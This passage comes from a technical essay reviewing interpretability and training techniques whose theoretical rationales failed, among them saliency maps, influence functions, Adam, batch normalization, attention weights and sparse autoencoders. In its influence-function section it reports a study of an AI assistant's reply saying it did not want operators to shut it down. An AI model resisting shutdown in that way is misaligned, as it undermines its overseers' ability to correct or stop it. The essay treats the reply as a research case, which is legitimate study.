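Suppose that, for the class "dog", a filter that detects ears has a weight of 0.5 and one that detects wheels has a weight of −1. Where the ear filter outputs 4 and the wheel filter outputs 0, the score is 2. If the wheel filter outputs 3 there instead, the score is −1, which the map shows as zero.

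Selvaraju and colleagues reasoned that the last convolutional layers offer the best compromise between meaning and position, because earlier layers detect simpler patterns and later ones lose spatial information. Grad-CAM located objects better than the plain gradient did, with an error rate of 56.5 per cent on the first guess, compared with 61.1 per cent. Grad-CAM's map is only 14 cells wide in some common networks, so the team also multiplied it by a guided backpropagation map to add detail, and called the result guided Grad-CAM.

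The arguments for these three methods are plausible, but none of them proves that the highlighted pixels are the ones the model relied on.

### Methods based on axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues believed that experiments could not show which maps were good, because a strange map might come from a bad method or from a good method applied to a model that relies on strange features. So they listed properties, which they called axioms, that any method should have, and designed a method to satisfy them.

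Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that is supposed to contain no information, such as a black image. The score for feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The program averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. For f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in output.

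This illustrates the axiom of completeness, that the scores of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′). A second axiom is that a feature that never affects the output scores zero. A third is linearity, which means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. Integrated gradients also give features the same scores in any two networks that compute the same function, however different the networks' designs.

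SHAP, another popular method, is also complete and linear. It builds on the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average effect of switching a feature from its baseline value to its actual one, taken over every order in which the features can be switched one at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients can disagree. If the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, while the Shapley value gives each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

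They also claimed that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. Their argument had gaps. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) describe counterexamples found by other researchers and prove that the method is unique under several different sets of axioms. They also note that it isn't always defined. For example, if the output is the larger of x₁ and x₂, and the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the function has no gradient at any point on the line.

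This part of the rationale failed, and researchers repaired it. But the repair only establishes which method satisfies the axioms, not whether people can use scores that satisfy them to answer their questions about a model.

### Maps of scrambled networks

A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should look different for a network that has learned something else, or nothing. Adebayo and colleagues based two tests on this idea.

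In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of those labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

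"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" scrambled Inception v3, a large network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, in 17 stages. It also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing, and ran the label test only on these.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
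| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but the map still covers most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients | Positive and negative scores get mixed up, but the object stays visible | The same |

Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation both failed. Integrated gradients are harder to classify. When Adebayo and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed attribution scores, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. But the maps still resembled the original when they ignored the signs, as many displays do.

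This happens because the gradient is multiplied by the input. Suppose four pixels in a row have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 is part of a digit and 0 is background. Random gradients of −2, 1, 3 and −1 give products of 0, 0, 3 and −1. Other random gradients would change the last two products, but the background would still be zero and the digit would still show up.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. Some of the saliency maps looked strikingly like this output. The researchers traced part of the resemblance to the structure of convolutional networks. In a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. In an area of uniform colour, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant.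 At an edge, the gradient changes, even if the filter is random.

This makes it risky to judge a map by eye. A person who sees the outline of a bird in the map of a bird photograph may conclude that the network relied on the bird, but an edge detector would have produced the same outline.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), Nie, Zhang and Patel worked out mathematically why guided backpropagation gives such clear pictures. They started with a network with one layer of random filters, each applied to every small patch of the image. A filter is active for a patch if the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products is positive. The backward pass then multiplies each active filter by the weight that connects it to the output and adds the result to the saliency map at the patch's position.

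Suppose a patch has two pixels with the values (1, 0), and there are four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two are active, and their average is (1, 0), the patch itself. The same happens with many random filters, because the active ones all point partly in the direction of the patch and cancel out in every other direction.

Guided backpropagation drops negative output weights, so it adds up only the active filters with positive weights, and the sum looks like the image patch. Doing this for every patch redraws the image. The plain gradient also includes the negative weights. In a random network, these are as common as positive ones, so the patch cancels out and the map is noise.

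The averaging works well only if there are many filters relative to the patch size, as there usually are in convolutional networks. For 3 × 3 colour patches, about 1,000 filters are enough to keep the error small. When Nie and colleagues connected every unit to the whole image, even 70,000 units gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

In a trained network, guided backpropagation reconstructs only part of the image. The filters have learned to detect edges and other patterns, so the method leaves out patches without those patterns and redraws the rest. The resulting map is cleaner, but it isn't specific to a particular decision. In VGG-16, a trained photograph classifier, the map was nearly the same whichever class Nie and colleagues chose to explain. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur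 hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

Nie and colleagues found that the early layers matter. When VGG-16 had entirely random weights, the map contained every fine detail of the photograph, but the background disappeared when the convolutional layers were trained. So guided backpropagation depends partly on the model, although it was nearly independent of it in the networks that Adebayo and colleagues scrambled.

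### Were the test images too easy?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had confounded the random-weights test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network has to use it, and a random network has nothing else to respond to, so even a perfect method might produce similar maps for both. ImageNet photographs can have the same problem, since many show a single object in the centre.

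They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should look different from a random network's map. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to pictures of digits. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify which shape, if any, had been added, and each reached 99 per cent accuracy. In another task, they put two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon. One always came from a group of five classes that the network had to name, and the other from a group that it had to ignore. The network's accuracy was about 77 per cent.

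In the paper's examples, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. Their maps highlighted the digit for one network and the added shape for the other. With the paired photographs, the maps highlighted the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random network.

This is good evidence against the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned, but much of the original conclusion still holds. Yona and Greenfeld tested only two methods, so their results don't apply to guided Grad-CAM or to integrated gradients with the signs removed. They also agree that a method whose maps don't depend on the model is useless for debugging it.

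Nie's explanation is also compatible with the new results. A network that always has to ignore baboons can learn filters that remove them early on, and guided backpropagation will then redraw only the espresso. A harder test would use two objects the network has learned to classify and check whether the highlighting moves when the user requests a map for the other one. In Nie's experiments with VGG-16, changing the class made almost no difference to the map.

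The reply also weakens the case for the methods that passed in 2018. If guided backpropagation can pass with suitable images, passing is weak evidence that a map is correct. Yona and Greenfeld suggested that the test may be too weak to use for choosing between methods.

### An impossibility theorem

Attribution methods that satisfy axioms, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, might seem safer. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists intensive care alerts, cancer diagnosis and clinical trial design among their applications. The clinical trial researchers interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival in the trial.

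Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such conclusions don't follow in general. They considered a user who wants to know how a model behaves near a particular input. For example, a loan applicant may ask whether a higher credit score would improve the chance of approval, and a doctor may ask whether changing the watermark on an X-ray would change the output. The user sees only a feature's score and applies some rule to it, such as that a positive score means raising the feature raises the output.

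The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about, as a black image or a set of training data normally does. Second, the possible models must include functions that behave in any given way near the input and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

Under these assumptions, no rule based on the scores of a complete and linear method is guaranteed to beat guessing. For example, if a user wants to tell rising outputs from falling ones, the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the output rises and its worst-case chance of being right when the output falls add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

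Three functions of one variable show why. Each equals 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at the input, x = 2.

| Function | Score from any complete method | Gradient at x = 2 | Output at x = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Rises steadily | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Rises to 1.5 at x = 1, then falls | 1 | −0.5 | 0.9 |

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. With only one variable, its score must equal the whole change, so the score is the same in each case. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features that don't interact, because each feature's contribution can be treated separately. The construction also works in reverse, so two models can behave identically near the input and have completely different scores.

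Sundararajan and colleagues used the first function in the table to argue against the gradient. Both the gradient and integrated gradients are calculated correctly for this function, but they measure different kinds of "importance". Integrated gradients measure what moved the output away from its baseline value, while the gradient measures what would happen if x changed slightly. Either method is misleading when used to answer the other's question. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently small changes, the gradient reliably distinguishes features that matter from those that don't.

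The theorem concerns the worst case, and real training might rarely produce the awkward functions in the proof. In the first of two replies to this objection, Bilodeau and colleagues consider very simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a bell curve. They calculate that, for a range of baselines, the score has the wrong sign for 25 to 50 per cent of these models.

The second is an experiment on three image datasets and five tabular ones, such as credit applications and wine measurements. The researchers trained ten networks on each dataset, chose 20 test examples, and tested whether each method could tell if raising a feature slightly would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the right answers by running the network on nearby inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The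 plain gradient did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

The image result is less damaging than it sounds because it concerns individual pixels, ten from each image, whereas most people look at a map to find a region. It still counts against using these scores to decide whether a particular input matters.

### Finding cues that nobody suspects

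Developers often hope that saliency maps will reveal when a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, one network that detected hip fractures relied partly on which scanner had taken the X-ray. Such a cue is called spurious because it predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately trained flawed models using X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to all the training images of one class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the same cue to other images made it switch to that class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

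They scored the similarity of maps on a scale from nearly 0 for unrelated images to 1 for identical ones, and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The results below are for hand X-rays and the hospital tag. The "ideal map" marks only the tag. SmoothGrad averages the plain gradient over many noisy copies of the image.

| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
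|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model's map of a tagged image, with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model's map of a tagged image, with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Flawed and sound models' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

A highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model uses it. The maps of the flawed model do highlight the tag (first row), but the maps of a model that ignores the tag highlight it almost as well (second row). With the dog photographs, the plain gradient's map was closer to the ideal for the sound model (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers were looking for it.

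The third row represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that maps would not alert this developer. The figures clearly support this conclusion for guided backpropagation, where the two models' maps are very similar. The maps are only weakly similar for the other three methods, but a developer usually has no sound model for comparison and couldn't tell from a different map that a missing tag is the cause.

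*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare kinds of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues that some of them may detect it. People may still struggle to notice or interpret a measurable difference between explanations, so studies with people are important.

Adebayo and colleagues ran a user study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the model's predictions. The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious cues.

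The control group gave the flawed model a median rating of 4, whether or not they knew about the cues. People with SmoothGrad maps gave it 3 in both conditions, and gave the sound model 4. The maps seem to have made them a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the flawed model. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, knew about the cues and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen, such as stripes. People who saw TCAV results without knowing about the cues didn't reject the flawed model.

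### Uses that survive

Some narrower uses of saliency maps don't depend on the failed rationales. The gradient correctly measures how the output responds to very small changes in the input and, in a linear model, to changes of any size. Integrated gradients are a correct way to divide the difference between an output and its baseline value among the input features. Sundararajan and colleagues mention insurance premiums, where the numerical score itself matters and someone may want to know how it was reached. Grad-CAM can find objects without training data on their locations, and developers can measure how well it does this.

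A map can also help to check a suspicion that a model relies on a particular visible cue. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map on images that contain the cue, for the class that the cue predicts, because a map of another image or class may show nothing. Maps often highlighted a tag that the model ignored, so a positive result needs confirmation by another method.

Researchers can test saliency maps on tasks where they already know what the model must use. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which only one object would give high accuracy, so they knew which object their networks had to use. They suggest using such tasks to choose a method for a particular purpose, since a method may do well on one task and badly on another. A developer could add an artificial tag to some medical scans, train one network that uses the tag and one that doesn't, and see whether the maps differ. If they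 do, that would support using the method for similar tags, but it would be little evidence that the method works for blurred backgrounds.

For many questions, running the model on altered inputs is more direct than using a saliency map. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that random trials can show whether an output depends on a feature, provided the output's rate of change has a known limit. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, the user cares about output changes of at least 0.01, and the feature can move by 0.05. Their formula then gives a 92 per cent chance of detecting a change that large with five random trials, and no false alarms. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a small watermark, it takes about 20,000 trials to raise the chance of detection above 90 per cent.

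When the user already has a cue in mind, the test can be much simpler. Adebayo and colleagues could identify their flawed models without saliency maps, by adding the tag to images that lacked it and counting how often the prediction changed.

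## What became of other techniques whose rationale failed?

Some techniques that lost their rationale later gained a sounder one, and others are still in dispute. Influence functions, which trace a model's output back to its training examples, were found to approximate a different quantity from the one their users wanted. Two techniques from outside safety are useful comparisons: Adam, a popular method for adjusting a network's weights, now has a proof that holds under certain conditions, and batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, now has a different explanation. Researchers still disagree about how far attention weights and sparse autoencoders explain what a model is doing. Losing the rationale did little harm when users could check directly whether the technique was working.

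### Influence functions and retraining

A developer who sees a strange output may want to know which training examples caused it. The direct test, called leave-one-out retraining, is to remove one example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Doing this for every example would take far too long, so *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the result from a single trained model.

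Let θ be the trained weights, and let θ₋z be the weights that minimise the total error on every training example except z. The estimate is

θ₋z − θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

where n is the number of examples and ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the error on z. H is the Hessian, a table of how fast the gradient of the average error changes as the weights change. Removing an example has a large effect if its gradient is large and the other examples do little to fix the weights in place.

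Suppose a model has one weight, θ, which estimates the average of 100 numbers, and its error on a number z is ½(θ − z)². If the average is 4, training ends at θ = 4. One of the numbers is 10. Its gradient is 4 − 10 = −6 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing it will change θ by −6/100, or −0.06. The average of the other 99 numbers is 3.939, so the true change is −0.061.

The derivation assumes that the error has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Both assumptions are true in this example but usually false for a neural network. Koh and Liang acknowledged this and argued that the estimates were still useful. They trained an image classifier with only 2,616 weights, removed each of the 100 most influential examples in turn, and continued training for 30,000 steps each time. The predicted and actual changes in error had a correlation of 0.86.

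They also showed a practical use. After mislabelling 10 per cent of the emails in a spam dataset, they used influence to choose which emails to check. This repaired the data faster than checking emails at random or those with the highest error. However, the spam filter was a simple linear model, for which the theory holds.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran the retraining test on larger networks. For a network with 2,600 weights that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was as high as 0.95. For ResNet-50, a much deeper network, it was 0.24 on the same task. In one very small network, training without weight decay lowered the rank correlation from 0.97 to 0.51. Several deep networks had higher correlations, above 0.6, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

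On the ImageNet photographs the correlations were below 0.15, but here the retraining test was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model a little longer without removing any images, its error on one test photograph fell by 0.68. Removing one of the 1.2 million images could easily have a smaller effect than that.

### The question the formula answers

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traces most of these errors to three causes: a network trained from scratch can end up at a different solution, practical versions of the formula include a term that keeps the weights near their current values, and developers usually stop training before the error reaches its minimum. The approximations needed to compute the formula added only small errors.

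The formula therefore approximates something else, which Bae and colleagues called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of weights θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

Here θˢ is the weights at which training stopped, f(θ, x) is the network's prediction for x, and D measures how far a prediction has moved. The sum keeps predictions on the training data close to what they were, the middle term increases the error on z, and the last term keeps the weights close to θˢ. The PBRF therefore shows how the existing model would change if it were made to forget z while otherwise staying much the same, whereas leave-one-out retraining shows what the model would have been like if it had been trained without z.

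The model with one weight shows the difference. Suppose training stops early, at θ = 3. The gradient for the number 10 is 3 − 10 = −7, so the formula gives −0.07, and the PBRF with a very small λ gives −0.071. If a developer removes the 10 and continues training to the end, θ rises to 3.939, a change of +0.94. Almost all of that change comes from the extra training, since removing a high number should lower an average. Bae and colleagues reasonably argue that the influence estimate is more informative than retraining in such a case. But retraining from θ = 0 without the 10, for the original number of steps, would change θ by −0.045, so the formula overstates the effect of leaving out the 10 by about half.

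They compared the formula with all three quantities on networks that recognised handwritten digits, removing 20 randomly chosen examples one at a time. The figures are correlations between each quantity and the influence estimates.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from current weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network with two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
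| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The individual figures for retraining are very uncertain because they come from only 20 examples. Random examples are also a harder test than the highly influential ones Koh and Liang used. The agreement with the PBRF is still clear, and it gives influence functions a definite meaning in networks that violate the original assumptions.

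Whether this repair is enough depends on the use. Bae and colleagues found that the PBRF could identify mislabelled examples, a task that doesn't require predicting the results of retraining exactly. It is less suitable for determining whether a model would still give dangerous advice if a certain document had never been in its training data.

### Influence in language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues used the repaired rationale in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) to study models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one reply they examined, an AI assistant said it did not want its operators to shut it down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared words with that reply, such as "continue" and "existing". In the largest model, the top passage was from a story in which a computer named Hal pleads with its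 crew to stay. Grosse and colleagues took results like this as a sign that such replies come from imitating similar text rather than from sophisticated planning.

That conclusion matters for safety, but the repaired rationale gives it only limited support. Grosse and colleagues checked that their fast approximation matched the PBRF, but said they had not addressed how well the PBRF captures what happens in training. They expected it to miss large reorganisations inside a network. They also searched only part of the training data and computed influence for the pretrained model rather than the fine-tuned assistant.

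A second repair comes closer to the original promise. Training is random, so the same data can produce many different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) ask how removing an example changes the distribution of those models. They prove that, after long enough training, influence functions give nearly the same answer as tracing an example's effect through every training step. The proof requires training to settle at a local minimum, but there can be more than one. On this view leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", because it takes many training runs to detect the effect of one example.

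These theories don't show whether the influential examples are the ones a user is looking for. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings tested, partly because a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) used a more controlled test. It trained two small language models, one on a full dataset and one on the same data without any of the sentences the researchers could find that had a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("the boy hurt himself"). It kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences should be influential for these questions.

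Three versions of the influence formula had mixed success. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten most influential training sentences had the right property. For reflexive pronouns, the highest share was 30 per cent, while an ordinary keyword search reached 100 per cent. For facts, such as which country Paris is the capital of, the highest share was 35 per cent. The researchers got these results by comparing each correct sentence with an almost identical wrong one, and most users wouldn't have a wrong version to compare.

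Many of the other sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to say "the boy hurt himself". In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two names involved, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Models may learn facts partly this way, so a low score doesn't prove that the method is wrong, but it does mean that a user can't assume an influential sentence states the fact in question. The models were small, and the researchers trained each one only once.

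Only some users have adopted the repair. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original form works poorly and then explains the PBRF. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses the PBRF to justify a new application, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) tests its estimates against the PBRF instead of against retraining. But *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) still describes influence functions as approximating the effect of removing an example and retraining. Other researchers have gone back to the original goal with different methods. *MAGIC* (2025) predicts the effect of changing the training data almost exactly, but it is hard to scale to many outputs at once.

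### Adam's convergence proof

Adam decides how far to move each weight at each training step. It divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of v, a running average of their squares. This makes the steps similar in size for weights with large and small gradients. After each new gradient g, the program updates v to

β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,

so a larger β₂ means a longer memory. A similar setting, β₁, controls the average of the gradients themselves. When Kingma and Ba introduced Adam in 2014, they included a proof that it converges on convex problems, the simplest kind, where every local minimum is a global one.

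Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2018), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, found an error in the proof and a one-dimensional problem on which Adam fails. In a similar example, a weight x must stay between −1 and 1, and its gradient repeats the pattern 3, −1, −1. The average gradient is positive, so x should go down to −1. Set β₁ to 0, so that Adam uses only the latest gradient, and β₂ to 0.1. Once the pattern has settled, the three steps are −1.05, +0.76 and +0.97 times the learning rate. They add up to +0.68, so x goes up to 1, the worst possible value. Adam divides each step by the square root of v, a running average of squared gradients. The large gradient raises v and so shrinks the one step in the right direction, but its effect on v has mostly faded by the time the small gradients arrive.

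Reddi and colleagues proposed a fix called AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far, so the effect of a large gradient doesn't fade. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found a mistake in AMSGrad's convergence proof and gave ways to repair it. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) showed that AMSGrad can also converge to a local maximum on some simple non-convex problems.

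Most people kept using Adam. The problem was hard to miss, since an early version of the paper by Reddi and colleagues won a best paper award at a leading conference (*Deep learning applied to computational mechanics*, 2022). *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) reports that Adam still seems to be more widely used than AMSGrad, despite AMSGrad's better guarantees.

Later proofs partly explain why this worked. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) analyzes the original algorithm, and *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) describes a sharp boundary between settings where it converges and settings where it can diverge. Adam converges if β₂ is above a threshold that depends on the problem. In the example above, raising β₂ to 0.999, a common default, keeps v close to its average of 3.67. The three steps become −1.57, +0.52 and +0.52,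 so x moves in the right direction overall.

The new guarantee is weaker than the old one seemed to be. In some cases, Adam only gets close to a point where the gradient is zero, and that point may not be the best solution. Developers also cannot easily work out in advance how large β₂ has to be. But they had already found by experience that large values worked, so the original counterexample applied to settings that few of them used.

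### Batch normalization

Batch normalization subtracts the average of a layer's signals over a small batch of training examples and divides by their standard deviation. The network then applies a learned scale and offset. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced the method in *Batch Normalization* (2015), and it made many image networks much faster to train. They attributed the speedup to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", the change in the distribution of later layers' inputs when training changes the early layers. The later layers have to adjust to this shift, and normalization was supposed to keep their inputs stable.

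Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* by adding random noise to the signals just after normalization and changing the noise's average and spread at every step. This made the inputs to later layers shift more than in a network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the ordinary normalized one, and better than the network without normalization.

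So stable inputs can't be the main reason the method works. Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change, so the gradient remains a good guide over longer steps. They supported this with measurements and proofs for simplified cases. Other researchers have suggested further explanations, and there may be more than one cause. Developers didn't need to wait for an answer, because they could compare training runs with and without normalization.

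### Attention weights as explanations

In many language models, a mechanism called attention gives each word of the input a weight, and the model combines information from the words in proportion to those weights. Many researchers have explained an output by highlighting the words with the largest weights, since a large weight seems to indicate importance. This rationale, like the one for early saliency maps, was more an intuition than a theory.

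In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged the idea that attention weights explain a model's output. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes their two main tests. In the first, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with other measures of importance, such as the gradient and the effect of deleting a word, and found no consistent correlation. In the second, they changed the weights and found that very different weights often gave almost the same output.

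In one example, a model reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and has to say where Sandra is. It gives the most weight to the second "garden", but shifting that weight to the first "garden", where John went, barely changes the output. This shows that the second "garden" was not essential, though the example favors the critics because both words give the same answer.

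Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that on some of the datasets, a model with fixed, equal weights did about as well as one with learned attention. Changing the weights there could hardly matter, so they excluded those datasets. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each input, without showing that any one model would produce them all. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to give similar outputs with different attention, they could not make the weights differ as much from the originals. The original weights were also more useful than the altered ones when supplied to a simpler network.

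The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that attention weights are not the only true account of how a model reached its output, but argued that the experiments had not ruled them out as one possible account.

Later work questioned the tests used by both sides. Chaszczewicz cites Neely and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that a poor correlation with another measure proves little unless that measure is correct, and who found that many such measures disagree. Serrano and Smith found that removing the words with the largest gradients changed a model's decision more easily than removing those with the most attention. Vashishth and colleagues replied that all these studies had used one type of task, and that attention explains more in other types.

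The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's output was still going on in 2023, according to Chaszczewicz. More experiments of the same kind are unlikely to end it, because researchers haven't agreed on what an attention weight is supposed to explain. Someone who wants to know whether a word affected the output can delete it and run the model again.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit inside a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. One theory is that the model represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across many units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate these patterns by rebuilding the model's internal signals from a large set of "features", only a few of which can be active at a time. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton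 and colleagues at Anthropic found features in a small model that responded to recognisable things, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. This encouraged the stronger claim that the method recovers the concepts the model itself uses.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, much as others had tested saliency maps. They trained the autoencoders on these models and had another AI system describe the resulting features. The descriptions scored about as well as those for trained models. Text is highly structured, and a random network preserves some of that structure, so a feature can be easy to describe even if the model did not learn it.

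The result is clearer evidence against the score than against the method. Features from a random network mostly respond to particular words, while some features from trained models respond to more abstract patterns. A score that doesn't distinguish between these is a poor test of whether a sparse autoencoder has found a model's own concepts.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful requests from a model's internal activations. A simple linear classifier trained directly on those activations did better than one that used sparse autoencoder features, especially on new kinds of request. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its research.

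Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) gave the main defence in the title of their paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. If a developer already knows what to look for and has labelled examples, a direct classifier has an obvious advantage. A sparse autoencoder may still help find something nobody thought to label. This defence is reasonable but weaker than the original claim, because a feature can suggest a useful hypothesis without being a unit of the model's own computation.

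*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) raised further doubts. Autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. On artificial data with known features, ordinary sparse autoencoders reconstructed the signals fairly well but recovered only a small share of the true features, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found them.

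### When the loss matters

Developers use Adam and batch normalization to make training work, and every run shows whether training worked. If the error stops falling, they can change a setting or try another method. The rationales were attempts to explain a success that anyone could measure, so correcting them changed little in practice.

Influence functions, attention weights and sparse autoencoders are different because their output is a claim about a model. A list of influential examples looks equally convincing whether it is right or wrong, and checking it can take a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to study how models learn grammar, and confirming its results by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Users who can't run such checks have to rely on the rationale. People who use MC dropout or saliency maps on unfamiliar inputs are in much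 the same position.

How much people rely on influence estimates depends on what they do with them. Someone who uses the estimates to look for wrong spam labels reads each email before changing its label, so a bad suggestion wastes a minute. A researcher who uses them to conclude that a model's objections to being shut down come only from imitating stories has no similar way to check that conclusion.

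A precise rationale is also easier to repair. Koh and Liang specified the quantity they were estimating, so Basu and colleagues could measure the error, and Bae and colleagues could work out what the formula gives instead. The assumptions in Adam's proof were explicit, so mathematicians could look for ones that worked. Nobody has been able to do the same for attention, because no one defined "importance" in a way that an experiment could contradict.

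## Why do techniques outlast their rationales?

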